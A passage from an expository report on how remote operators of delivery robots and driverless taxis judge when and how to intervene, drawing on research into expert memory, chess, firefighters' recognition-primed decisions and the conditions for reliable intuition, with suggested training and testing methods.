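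The statistics probably make the difference in timing look more certain than it is. The 27 people each went through four tunnels, giving 108 intervention times. Subtracting the 12 averages (three groups in four tunnels) leaves 96 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating chance variation. The researchers used all 96 to test the effect of expertise. But each person's expertise is the same in every tunnel, so the test should have had only 24 degrees of freedom (27 people minus three group averages).

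Judging by the larger number, the analysis seems to have treated four decisions by one person as decisions by four people. A patient person is likely to be patient in every tunnel, so the decisions are not independent. If a person's times in any two tunnels have a correlation of ρ (rho), the correct test statistic is the reported one divided by 1 + 3ρ. The reported value was 5.35, and with 24 degrees of freedom the corrected value must exceed 3.40 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result is therefore significant only if ρ is below about 0.19, and ρ could easily be higher.

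The degrees of freedom in the comparison of ground covered imply that the robot ran alone only once in each tunnel, so there were four runs to compare with the novices' 44. A test with so few runs could easily miss a real benefit, so the study does not show that novices' help was useless. The overall test across the three groups and the robot alone also gave p = 0.036, which means that no difference between two groups could have a p-value below about 0.004. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report values below 0.001, so at least one of these figures must be wrong unless the comparisons used different data.

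Allowing only one intervention also made waiting more valuable than it would be in most control rooms. Someone who used it on an early hesitation could do nothing about the real failure later, whereas a working operator can usually help again. The study is still the closest of those discussed here to a remote operator's job, and it gives a plausible reason why experienced people might wait. But it is too small and its analysis too uncertain to show how much later they step in, or that their help was better because of its timing.

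### What "faster" should mean

Even if the tunnel results turn out to be weak, there is a good argument for waiting in some situations. Suppose that guiding a stuck robot out takes 30 seconds, and that the operator can watch for 10 seconds before deciding. Helping at once delays the robot by 30 seconds. Waiting first costs at most 10 seconds if the robot frees itself, and 40 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it frees itself, the expected delay from waiting is at most

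10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p seconds.

This is less than 30 seconds whenever p is above one third. An operator who knows that this robot usually gets out of a corner but never off a kerb should therefore wait in the corner and help at once at the kerb. A beginner who doesn't know the difference may follow the same rule in both places. The calculation assumes that the robot has stopped safely and isn't blocking anyone. In traffic, a few seconds of waiting may do far more harm than an unnecessary intervention.

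"Faster" should therefore mean that an operator needs less time to judge correctly whether the robot needs help and what kind, rather than that the operator takes over sooner. An operator who understands at once but chooses to wait can have the same takeover time as one who is slow to understand.

A viewing-time test can distinguish these two operators. Each operator would watch clips of robots that hesitate, predict whether each robot will recover without help and, if not, say what help it needs. The robot should recover in some clips and not in others, so that nobody can score well by always helping or always waiting. Each recording has a known ending, so the tester can check the prediction against it.

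On the job, operators could press a key to show that they have assessed the scene and decided to watch. The record would distinguish a deliberate wait from a slow start, but an operator could press the key without having understood much, so the company would need to check some of these decisions with questions. It should count unnecessary interventions as well as late ones, because rewarding only quick responses will encourage operators to behave like the novices in the tunnels.

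### Copying an expert's eye movements

Gegenfurtner and colleagues suggest replaying an expert's eye movements over the image to teach trainees what to look at and in what order. Robbins and Chapman recommend teaching new drivers to search more widely from side to side. Both recommendations assume that better looking leads to better understanding, but experts could instead be looking in the right places because they already understand the scene.

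In *Augmented Feedback and the Development of Driver Search and Scan Patterns*, also from 1972, Mourant and Rockwell gave one novice driver special training before and after an ordinary driving course. The driver then scanned more widely and used the mirrors more than a comparison group of novices. In a later experiment, novice drivers searched the road better after watching videos of an expert's eye movements. These results show that training can change eye movements, but not that the drivers understood more of what they saw.

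Konstantopoulos (2009) notes in *Investigating drivers' visual search strategies* that several courses designed to improve novices' scanning had limited success. Konstantopoulos, Chapman and Crundall propose in *Exploring the ability to identify visual search differences* that drivers be shown examples of both good and bad scanning. Trainees may not see what makes one example better, so they would probably need someone to explain the difference.

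An expert's gaze also doesn't show everything the expert notices. If experts pick up information at the edges of their vision, a trainee who follows the same path of fixations may miss things that the expert noticed without looking at them. The path also suits only the scene the expert was viewing. An operator might look behind a lorry because workers were unloading it and one of them could step out. A trainee who learned only to look behind lorries would waste time on a parked one with nobody near it, and might ignore a skip that could also hide a worker.

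Konstantopoulos and colleagues attribute learners' narrow search partly to not knowing where and when to look. If that is right, training should teach them this, and eye movements are useful mainly for drawing attention to it. A trainer could replay an expert's gaze and stop at important moments to ask why the expert looked there and what might happen next. Courses in hazard perception, the skill of noticing and predicting dangerous situations on the road, often combine demonstration, explanation and practice in this way.

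To find out whether the gaze replay itself helps, a company could give one group the replay with the explanation and another group the explanation alone, then test both on new scenes. The company should record where people look and also ask them what is about to happen. If the replay group looks in better places but predicts no better than the other group, its members have learned to copy the expert's gaze without the knowledge behind it.

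## How experts' memory makes a scene quick to understand

The knowledge that guides where experts look is largely a store of familiar patterns in long-term memory. Someone who recognises a pattern takes in several things at once instead of working them out one by one. Some of the best evidence for this comes from chess, where researchers can show a player a position for a few seconds and count the pieces the player remembers.

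### Five seconds at a chessboard

In the 1940s, Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how strong and weak chess players choose a move. Masters considered better moves than weaker players did, but they didn't consider more moves or look further ahead. De Groot then showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

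In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers shuffled the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage also disappeared, so it did not come simply from a better memory.

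The master also did worse than de Groot's players, probably because some positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained of not getting the "sense" of these. On nine positions with no exchange under way, the master scored 81%, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. An operator who joins a robot halfway through an event may have a similar problem, because the scene matches neither the usual beginning nor the usual end.

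Three players is a very small sample, but later studies support the main result. One correction, reported in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory* (Gobet, 2000), is that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions. They still correctly place only about 5.5 of 25 pieces after a short look, and no more than 70% after a full minute. Experienced operators should therefore be quick to understand ordinary roadworks but lose much of their advantage on a street after a flood, where little is in its usual place.

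### From chunks to templates

Chase and Simon explained these results with chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises as single units. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master who remembers 20 pieces must fit about four into each. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they also filmed players copying a position that stayed in view. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at one glance, so a longer pause probably marked a new chunk. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, while long-term memory holds the pieces.

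This theory did not fit some later findings well. Gobet cites a 1976 experiment in which doing another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it hardly affected recall. According to the theory, the other task should have pushed the labels out of short-term memory. In a replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, masters also used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

Gobet and Simon (1996) therefore extended the theory in *Templates in chess memory*. They proposed that a chunk that keeps recurring with small variations grows into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. Delaney (2018) writes in *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* that a template may cover about 12 pieces, and that each slot can hold a piece, a square or a smaller chunk. A template is one kind of schema, which is a stored pattern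 of a type of situation with slots for the details.

Filling a slot is much quicker than learning something new. Gobet gives estimates of about eight seconds to create a chunk and two seconds to add a detail to an existing one. In a related computer model of digit memory, attaching a detail to a prepared structure takes 0.2 seconds. At these rates, storing five details takes ten seconds without slots and one second with them. The figures come from chess and digits, so they can't predict how long an operator takes to build situation awareness. But they show how someone could build it much faster without thinking faster in general.

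Experts' memory may depend on more than familiar visual patterns. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang's argument that strategic knowledge also helps experts remember positions that don't look alike. If so, an operator may recognise the same kind of roadworks in two cities even when the signs and barriers look different.

### A van with its hazard lights on

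Suppose a driverless taxi has stopped behind a van in a narrow street, and a remote assistant is asked whether the taxi should go round it. A beginner sees a van that isn't moving. An experienced assistant notices flashing hazard lights and an open rear door, and uses these cues to retrieve a schema for a delivery stop from memory. The schema's slots come with default values, which the assistant then checks. The table shows what such a schema might contain.

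| Slot | Default | What the assistant looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Where the driver is | In a nearby building, back soon | Someone walking towards the van |
| What the van will do | Stay where it is for a minute or two | Brake lights, or a door closing |
| What the van hides | The driver or a pedestrian, about to step out | Feet under the van, movement in the gap ahead of it |
| Which way round is possible | The opposite lane | Oncoming cars and cyclists |

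If the van instead has its brake lights on and stands behind a row of cars, these cues retrieve a schema for a queue. The assistant then expects by default that the van will move when the cars ahead do, and looks past it for a traffic light. The image has hardly changed, but the assistant interprets the van differently, and the taxi should probably wait.

The schema helps experts understand the scene and predict what will happen next at the same time, and it may also bring a suitable action to mind. It could also explain why experts look at relevant places sooner, since each unchecked slot gives them something to look for. However, the schema's defaults are only guesses until the operator checks them.

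### Long-term working memory

An operator also has to remember a scene while doing other things. In 1995, psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts do this with long-term working memory, the ability to store task information in long-term memory and retrieve it almost as fast as from short-term memory.

According to *Surviving task interruptions* (Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, 2006), starting a familiar task activates a memory structure that the person has built through practice. The person links each new piece of information to cues in that structure and to things they already know, and only a few cues have to stay in short-term memory. An interruption may drive these cues out, but the links survive. When the person returns, remembering what the task was restores the cues, and the cues restore the details. The assistant who returns to the delivery van might think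 "delivery stop", then "driver", and then remember that the driver went into the bakery.

The clearest evidence comes from two people, known as SF and DD, who trained themselves to repeat very long strings of digits. They gave groups of digits a meaning. Delaney gives the example of reading 4, 6, 4 as the start of a ten-mile running time of 46 minutes and 40-odd seconds. SF and DD then attached each group to a place in a hierarchy they had prepared, and went through the hierarchy again to recall the digits. Gobet doubts much of the wider theory but accepts it for this task.

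These skills are narrow. A memory expert called Rajan learned to repeat 26 arbitrary symbols after eight practice sessions, but only by converting them into digits. In another study that Delaney describes, a woman who had never played chess took 50 hours to learn to memorise chess positions, but the skill was no use for playing. Training operators to memorise street scenes might likewise improve their scores on a rebuilding test without improving their work.

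High recall isn't always a sign of expertise. Gobet cites several studies in which doctors of intermediate experience remembered more about a case than experts did, perhaps because the experts reached a diagnosis sooner or remembered only what mattered. Testers should therefore ask operators about details that affect the decision, rather than everything on the screen.

### What an interruption destroys

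Most adults are skilled readers, so researchers have used reading to test whether long-term working memory survives interruptions. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma showed students texts of 12 sentences, one sentence at a time. Halfway through, the students spent 30 seconds checking multiplications. When they had six seconds to read each sentence, the interruption didn't measurably affect how well they later recognised the text's claims. This was also true when they checked the multiplications as fast as they could, which left little time to rehearse the text.

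Interruptions did harm when the students had only 2.5 seconds per sentence. They correctly recognised 1.54 fewer statements on average, 0.29 from the part they read before the interruption and 1.25 from the part they read after it. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma take this pattern as support for long-term working memory, because rival theories predict a loss in the earlier part. But the gap of 0.96 between the two losses could easily be chance. The reported standard deviations (2.69 for each part and 3.48 for the total) imply that the difference between the losses has a variance of 2(2.69² + 2.69²) − 3.48², or about 16.8. With 24 students, the standard error is √(16.8/24), or 0.84, so the gap is only 1.15 standard errors.

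Recognising a statement is also easier than understanding a text. In *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015) used passages from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and asked questions that required connecting information across paragraphs. When 15 seconds of arithmetic followed each paragraph, 24 students answered an average of 9.0 of 16 questions correctly, compared with 10.8 without interruptions. In a second experiment, interruptions again reduced comprehension but not recognition of individual facts.

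In the third experiment, a short pause before each interruption prevented the loss in comprehension. Students correctly answered 5.6 of eight questions without interruptions, 4.5 with them, and 5.6 when the screen went blank for 15 seconds before each interruption. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that the pause let readers finish connecting what they had read, or leave themselves a mental bookmark. They see their results as evidence against long-term working memory. Delaney and Ericsson (2016), in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, explain the same results within the theory, and Delaney argues that how much people retain is still the surprising part.

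For a control room, the difference between remembering facts and remembering how they connect matters more than which theory is right. An operator who switches robots abruptly may remember the van, the bakery and the cyclist but forget the conclusion that the cyclist will reach the gap just as the driver returns. If the first robot has stopped safely, a few quiet seconds before each switch might help the operator remember that conclusion. The participants in these experiments weren't watching a street, so a company should test the pause before adding it to its procedures.

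### Pilots' memory and their situation awareness

If experts rely on learned memory skills, general working-memory capacity should matter less to them than to beginners. This capacity is how much information a person can hold while processing it, whatever the subject, and it is fairly stable over time. Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane compared the roles of this capacity and long-term working memory in pilots.

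*New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* (Doane, 2003) describes a set of tests whose participants included 52 US Navy student and instructor pilots. To measure capacity, the researchers showed pilots two to four attitude indicators, instruments that display an aircraft's tilt, and asked them to remember the horizon angle and a number from each. To measure memory skill, they showed two cockpit displays for 40 seconds, had the pilots count backwards in threes, then asked them to recall one of the displays. In some trials, the second display showed where the first would lead within 5 to 10 seconds. In others, the instruments contradicted each other, much like shuffled chess pieces.

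In the situation awareness task, pilots received a target heading, altitude and airspeed, chose control movements to reach them, then judged whether a later cockpit display was consistent with reaching them. Experts and novices had similar working-memory capacity, but experts had better memory skill, and the two measures were uncorrelated. Capacity predicted novices' errors in choosing controls, while memory skill predicted experts' performance on the awareness task. *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness* (2004) reports a similar pattern, in which both abilities mattered but spatial capacity was the best predictor for novices and spatial memory skill was the best for experts.

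Both the memory test and the awareness task, however, required pilots to relate one cockpit display to a later one, so part of the link between them may reflect skill at relating displays rather than memory in general. The comparison also involved different pilots at each level of experience, so it can't show that individual pilots came to depend less on memory capacity as they gained experience. Capacity may remain important, since in a later study of 36 pilots, *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise*, capacity and expertise together explained 58% of the variation in one measure of situation awareness.

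The results are still a reason for a company to treat new operators differently. Doane suggests designing systems that require little working memory. In a control room, this could mean keeping the robot's route and the reason for its request on the screen. Experienced operators may not need these reminders in familiar scenes, but would probably benefit from them in unfamiliar ones, where they have no suitable schema.

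### Switching between robots

In both template theory and long-term working memory theory, experts quickly store familiar material in long-term memory, but the theories differ on how. In template theory, a scene has to match a template before the template's slots are available. In long-term working memory theory, experts use learned skills to link information to cues they can recreate later. Ericsson and Kintsch, who proposed this theory, reject the idea of slots that can hold any item regardless of its meaning in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots* (2000).

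Gobet argues that long-term working memory is too vague to test properly, and too powerful where it does make predictions. If chess masters had a ready-made structure for all 64 squares, they should remember random positions much better than they do. They should also cope when someone reads out the pieces in a jumbled order, but this makes their recall worse. Template theory explains both findings, because both conditions make templates harder to recognise. However, Oulasvirta and Saariluoma argue that if people kept a label for an interrupted task in short-term memory, demanding arithmetic should have erased it.

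Chess players who see several boards in a row are the closest comparison to an operator with several robots. They have difficulty once there are four or five boards, which fits template theory's limit of about four items. With a special memory technique and 150 practice sessions, one master reached a plateau at about eight boards. Practice can therefore raise the limit, as long-term working memory theory would suggest, but in this case it took a lot of practice and did not remove the limit.

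An operator who spends a few minutes with each robot has much more time than these players, who saw each board for only a few seconds. Even if each chunk takes eight seconds to store, the operator can store 15 new ones in two minutes. Both theories therefore predict that the operator will remember a good deal about each robot, but they differ on why memory might fail. According to template theory, the main danger is a scene that fits no template, because the operator has to store it slowly and may run out of time. Long-term working memory theory puts more weight on whether the operator had time to form links and has distinctive cues on returning. The operator could then confuse three robots at three similar roadworks more easily than three robots in quite different places. Delaney expects general working-memory capacity to matter more when memories interfere in this way, so it might affect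 even experienced operators.

A company could find out which problem is worse by having operators leave recorded feeds and return to them. It would vary how familiar the scenes are, how similar they are and how long the operator sees each one before switching. When operators return to a feed, the company would ask them about individual facts and what is about to happen.

The feeds should keep running while the operator is away, because a street, unlike a chessboard or a page, changes in the meantime. Perfect recall of where the van's driver was three minutes ago could even mislead an operator who doesn't check again. A returning operator can use old memories to decide what to look for, but must get quickly changing details from the live view.

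## Recognition-primed decisions, and drawing out what experts recognise

An experienced operator who recognises wet cement or a delivery stop often knows straight away what to do. Psychologist Gary Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a familiar type of situation and acts on the first workable option that comes to mind. Klein's team developed the idea by interviewing fire officers. A company can use the same kind of interview to find out what its own best operators notice.

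### Commanders who said they made no decisions

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports a study, done for the US Army, of how commanders decide what to do at a fire. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who all had at least 12 years' experience and averaged 23. The officers described 32 challenging incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently.

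Most commanders did not feel they were choosing at all. The researchers had expected them to be too rushed to weigh many options, and had guessed that they would compare just two. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein interviewed warned that the interview would be short, because chiefs don't make decisions. The table shows how the researchers classified the 156 decision points, with one unusual fire at an oil pumping station counted separately.

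| How the commander chose | Pumping station | Other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 10 | 117 | 127 (81%) |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 (11.5%) |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 (7%) |

The researchers found only three cases in which a commander thought of a particular earlier fire, probably because hundreds of similar fires had merged into general patterns in the commanders' memories. In one of the three, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning building, remembered another billboard falling into the street, and moved the crowd back. When commanders did compare options, they usually based the choice on a single consideration, such as safety or time.

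The pumping-station fire shows how commanders fare when their experience doesn't cover the situation. An oil tank ruptured in midwinter, and the fire took a week to contain. The local commanders had never seen anything like it, and one said that "our heads were like stone". They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day planning. Eventually they brought in consultants who knew such fires and saw at once what was needed. Recognition accounted for only 45% of decisions in this incident, compared with 87% in the others. The fire matters to a company with robots on city streets, because its operators will also meet situations for which long service has not prepared them. ShadowBox Training, which sells courses in decision-making, considers the fire untypical and not very relevant to training.

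### What recognition provides

Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, lists four products of recognition: the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals and typical actions. For the assistant whose taxi is stuck behind a delivery van, recognition brings to mind what to look for, what to expect, a goal (getting past without hitting anyone who steps out) and a typical action (going round when the opposite lane is clear).

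The cues and expectations are a large part of situation awareness, so in this model a person who understands the scene has already done much of the deciding. This is also why simple rules don't turn beginners into experts. A rule to get out when the roof is about to collapse doesn't help someone who can't recognise the signs. At a fire in a plastics factory, a crew reported that part of the roof felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people, so the commander climbed up to check, then ordered everyone off.

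*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three forms of recognition-primed decision. In the simplest, a match, the person recognises the situation and does the usual thing. For example, one firefighter took the hoses into a burning house because spraying from outside would have driven the fire further in. The firefighter had taken account of the fire, the structure of the house and the distance to other buildings, but never felt there was another option.

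The second form is diagnosis, which people need when events don't match what they expect. They look for an explanation that fits what they see, and replace it if new evidence contradicts it. In the 1988 study, a crew sprayed water on the apparent source of a house fire, with little effect. The officer in charge noticed that the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet, had no idea why, and ordered everyone out. Within a minute, the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think the officer noticed the mismatch between the heat and the quiet, since a fire that hot is normally noisy. The officer left without completing a diagnosis, which suggests that people can act on noticing that something is wrong before they can explain it.

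The third form is mental simulation, in which people imagine carrying out an option to see whether it would work. A commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from a sign support on a road bridge. The usual harness fastens at the front, and the commander imagined that turning her over to fit it would endanger her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback. The commander then thought of the belt firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and sent for it. This took less than a minute, and the commander never compared two options side by side.

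The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler. Someone who takes the first option that seems workable saves time but may miss a better one, and their mental simulation of that option can overlook problems if they leave out relevant details.

### What the interviews can prove

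The 156 decisions are recollections, and the people who classified them also created the model. They did not formally check whether two coders would agree. However, random mistakes can't explain the result, because the coders would need to have misclassified about 50 of the 127 recognition decisions for the true share to fall below half. The interviewers also looked for signs of deliberate comparison first, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

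A more serious problem is how they counted decisions. If an officer could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. They therefore counted many moments when the officer saw nothing to decide, and nearly all of these will be classed as recognition. The 81% depends partly on how many such moments they included. It is good evidence that experienced commanders often act without comparing options, but not a precise measure of how often.

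The study also had no inexperienced officers for comparison. Beginners may compare options just as rarely at a fire, but choose worse ones. Klein and colleagues did not study whether the commanders' decisions were correct, though they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They describe their data as a source of hypotheses rather than "firm evidence" for the model.

The study also cannot show how quickly experts build situation awareness, because the researchers measured only the time commanders spent choosing an action. They later acknowledged that this left out the time spent understanding the situation, often the most important part. They estimated that the commanders made 78% of their decisions in under a minute, but they counted answers such as "immediately" as under a minute.

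Later interviews produced similar findings to the first ones. Klein reports that recognition generally accounted for 80–90% of decisions in his team's studies, and that other researchers have replicated this. For *The role of expertise in dynamic risk assessment*, Okoli, Watt and colleagues (2016) interviewed 16 experienced fire officers in Britain and Nigeria about 65 decisions, and also concluded that the officers relied on recognising patterns. But studies that use the same kind of interview have the same weaknesses, so more interviews can't settle whether experts' first ideas are good.

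### First options in chess and sport

Experiments can examine that question directly by asking people for their first idea, then for others, and grading them all. In a 1995 chess experiment that Klein describes, the first moves players thought of were much better than chance. Chance is a low standard, since most legal moves in a typical position are poor.

In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) showed 34 chess players four positions and gave them 15 seconds to choose a move. The players then had 45 seconds to list other possible moves and four minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters graded the moves with the help of a chess program. The ten strongest players, all with master-level ratings, thought of their best moves first, and their 15-second choices were as good as their final ones. The weaker groups listed moves in no particular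 order of quality and chose better with more time.

This fits the model, but ten masters and four positions are too few to show that extra time has no value for masters. The difference between the groups' gains from extra time was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Masters didn't think of fewer moves than the others, so their advantage did not come from having only one idea.

In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 92 players, most of them below master level. The first moves the players thought of were not significantly better than their later ones. Players kept the first move as their final choice only 37% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random from two or three options. The graders' average score rose from 2.3 for moves made in 15 seconds to 2.9 for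 moves made with more time, which casts doubt on Raab and colleagues' conclusion that the players' quick choices were no worse than their considered ones.

Evidence from sport is consistent with the masters' results. Medvegy and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment by Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab, in which experienced athletes produced their best options first and chose the first one more than 60% of the time. They also cite a 2012 chess study in which extra thinking helped even players about as strong as the middle group in Medvegy's study. Good first ideas therefore seem to require very high skill, and experience alone may not be enough.

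Few remote operators will have practised as much as a chess master, and a camera feed, unlike a chessboard, hides part of the situation. If a robot has stopped safely, most operators should therefore take some time to check their first idea, for example by imagining what the robot and the people around it will do next. An operator steering a moving vehicle may have to act on the first workable idea, which is a good reason to give that job to people whose first ideas have proved sound in tests.

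### The critical decision method

Experts who act on recognition often can't say what they recognised, so asking them to write down their rules produces little of use. Klein's team therefore turned its interviews into a procedure called the critical decision method. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain that experts handle routine cases too automatically to describe, and that in a completely new situation they are no longer experts. So the interview covers an unusual case that the expert could handle because of experience.

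The first step is to choose a recent incident, ideally from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might well have failed. Mistakes are useful too. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, and can draw a map. The interviewer then goes through the story again to build a timeline of what happened and what the expert noticed and did, and marks the points where another person might have acted differently.

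Next, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard at each of these points, what they expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve, what else they could have done, and what information they lacked. Interviewers should ask what the expert was noticing at that moment rather than just why they acted, because people asked for reasons often invent plausible ones. Finally, the interviewer asks what a less experienced person would have missed or done wrong, to separate the cues that only skilled people use from those that everyone sees.

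In one project that Klein and MacGregor describe, paramedics identified signs of a heart attack that appear before the standard symptoms, and the researchers based a training video on the list. In another, they compared the accounts of student and instructor tank commanders to show what the students overlooked.

In the fire study, each interview lasted about two hours, preferably with two interviewers, and coding an incident took another three to seven hours. With two interviewers, 20 incidents would take 140 to 220 hours of staff time. A company should therefore interview its best performers, who may not be the most senior or the most talkative.

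Its main weakness is that it relies on memory. Okoli and colleagues argue that officers don't easily forget incidents that tested their skills, even after ten years. But a vivid memory can still be wrong, and a fire leaves little evidence to check it against. A control room can record the video, the robot's data and the operator's commands, which gives the interviewer more to check. The interviewer should let the operator tell the story first, then use the recording to correct the timeline. An operator who watches the recording first may describe what it shows rather than what they noticed at the time.

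### A stuck robot

This invented incident shows how the method would work in a control room. A delivery robot stops beside a street tree and sends an alert that its path is blocked. The only obstacle in view is a litter bin. An experienced operator has the robot back up half a metre instead of sending it round the bin, and it then drives on without trouble.

The interviewer and the operator build a timeline from the operator's account and the log. The operator opened the feed, saw the bin after four seconds and thought of steering round it. Three seconds later, they noticed that the wheels were turning while the picture stayed still. At 12 seconds, they stopped the robot from trying to go forward, and at 20 seconds they told it to back up. The picture began to move almost at once.

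The interviewer asks what the operator saw just before stopping the robot. The operator mentions the wheels and then, after some thought, that the horizon was tilted although the pavement was level. These signs suggested that a wheel had dropped into the soil around the tree, where fallen leaves hid the edge. The operator expected driving forward to dig the wheel in deeper, and wanted to free it before that happened. If backing up had failed, the operator would have called a field crew. The operator says a beginner would have believed the alert and tried to steer round the bin.

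For a trainer to use these answers, the company needs to record each sign with the change to expect and the time by which that change should appear. In the plastics factory fire, the commander knew that smoke turns whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is hitting the source. The smoke stayed dark, so the commander concluded that the fire was further inside. A cue list for robot operators can have the same three parts. The times below are also invented, and a company would take its own from recordings.

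| Sign | What it suggests | What should happen next | What a beginner may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels turn but the picture stays still | The robot is slipping or caught on something | The picture moves within 2 seconds of backing up; if not, call a crew | Keep driving forward |
| The horizon tilts on level pavement | A wheel has dropped off an edge | The tilt shrinks as the robot backs up; if it grows, stop | Blame the nearest visible obstacle |
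| Leaves cover the ground beside a tree | They may hide a soft or sunken patch | The edge comes into view as the robot backs away | Treat the ground as flat |
| Wheels are still, the horizon is level and someone is standing ahead | The robot is waiting for the person to move | The robot sets off within 5 seconds of the way clearing | Step in too early |

The last row comes from asking the operator when the same alert would have meant something else. Trainers need this contrast because a learner who sees only robots with dropped wheels may start backing up every robot that stops. Learners could watch clips of both situations, say what they would do, and compare their answers with those of several skilled operators.

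### Checking the cue list

An operator's explanation may be wrong even if the decision was right. Like the officer who felt a sixth sense in the burning house, operators may not know which signs they used, and may later think of ones that only sound reasonable. The company should treat the signs on the list as guesses until it has checked them.

The company first needs to check whether each sign predicts what the operator says it does. It can search its recordings for stops with a tilted horizon and count how many involved a dropped wheel. It also has to look at stops without the tilt, because the sign is useless if it is equally common with and without a dropped wheel. Suppose that 40 of 50 robots with a dropped wheel showed a tilt, but so did 90 of 450 robots that had stopped for other reasons. The tilt would be four times as common when a wheel had dropped (80% against 20%), but only 40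 of the 130 tilted robots, or 31%, would have a dropped wheel. The tilt would be worth teaching as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof of a dropped wheel.

The company can also check whether skilled operators really use the sign. It can edit some clips so that the horizon looks level, then ask operators who haven't seen those clips why the robot has stopped. If they do worse than on the original clips, the tilt was probably helping them. If they do just as well, they are relying on something else, and the interviewer should go back and ask what it is.

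## Checking whether a job can produce reliable intuition

In some jobs, people never learn to read a situation reliably, however long they do the work. A stockbroker with 20 years' experience may feel as sure about a share price as a fire officer does about whether a roof will collapse, but the fire officer has better grounds for confidence. Before a company pays to identify the cues its best operators use and teach them to others, it should check that the job has reliable cues and gives operators a chance to learn them.

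### Two researchers who expected to disagree

Psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. The officer school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate, which he called the illusion of validity. Gary Klein had the opposite experience, having studied fire officers whose first ideas usually worked.

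Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to establish when professionals' intuitions deserve trust, and they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they treat skilled intuition as recognition and conclude that it is reliable only under two conditions. The situation must offer high-validity cues, meaning visible signs that reliably indicate what is happening or will happen. People must also have enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback.

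Neonatal nursing meets both conditions, because infected babies show early signs and an experienced nurse has seen enough sick babies to learn them. Some nurses could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but could not at first explain how. Interviews about particular cases revealed the cues they were using. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

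Stockbroking fails the first condition. If public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so brokers cannot learn to predict prices from experience. Long-range political forecasting seems similar. Kahneman and Klein cite a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

A cue can be valid even if it doesn't predict the outcome every time. Good poker players lose many hands but still win more over time than bad ones. An operator who can tell which pedestrians are likely to step off the kerb has a real skill, even if many of them stay where they are.

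### What they still disagreed on

Kahneman and Klein both think that most intuitive judgements are sound, but their hunches differ about how many are not. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually compare professionals with the best people in the same field, whereas those in Kahneman's compare them with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician can therefore do better than any beginner but still do worse than the formula.

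Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than people in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in only eight. They agree that formulas do better when cues are weak, because a formula applies them consistently, and when cues are so strong that people err only through inattention. They still disagree about what it means when staff resist a formula. Kahneman tends to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt formal methods.

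They also had different people in mind when they discussed overconfidence. Kahneman was thinking of professionals who apply their knowledge to a task it does not fit, such as analysts who think they can predict a company's share price because they understand the company well. Klein was thinking of experts who notice when a situation in their usual work is unfamiliar. These experts seem less prone to overconfidence, perhaps partly because their mistakes can put them in danger. A remote operator's mistakes endanger other people, so this restraint may be weaker in a control room.

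### Occupations in which experience pays

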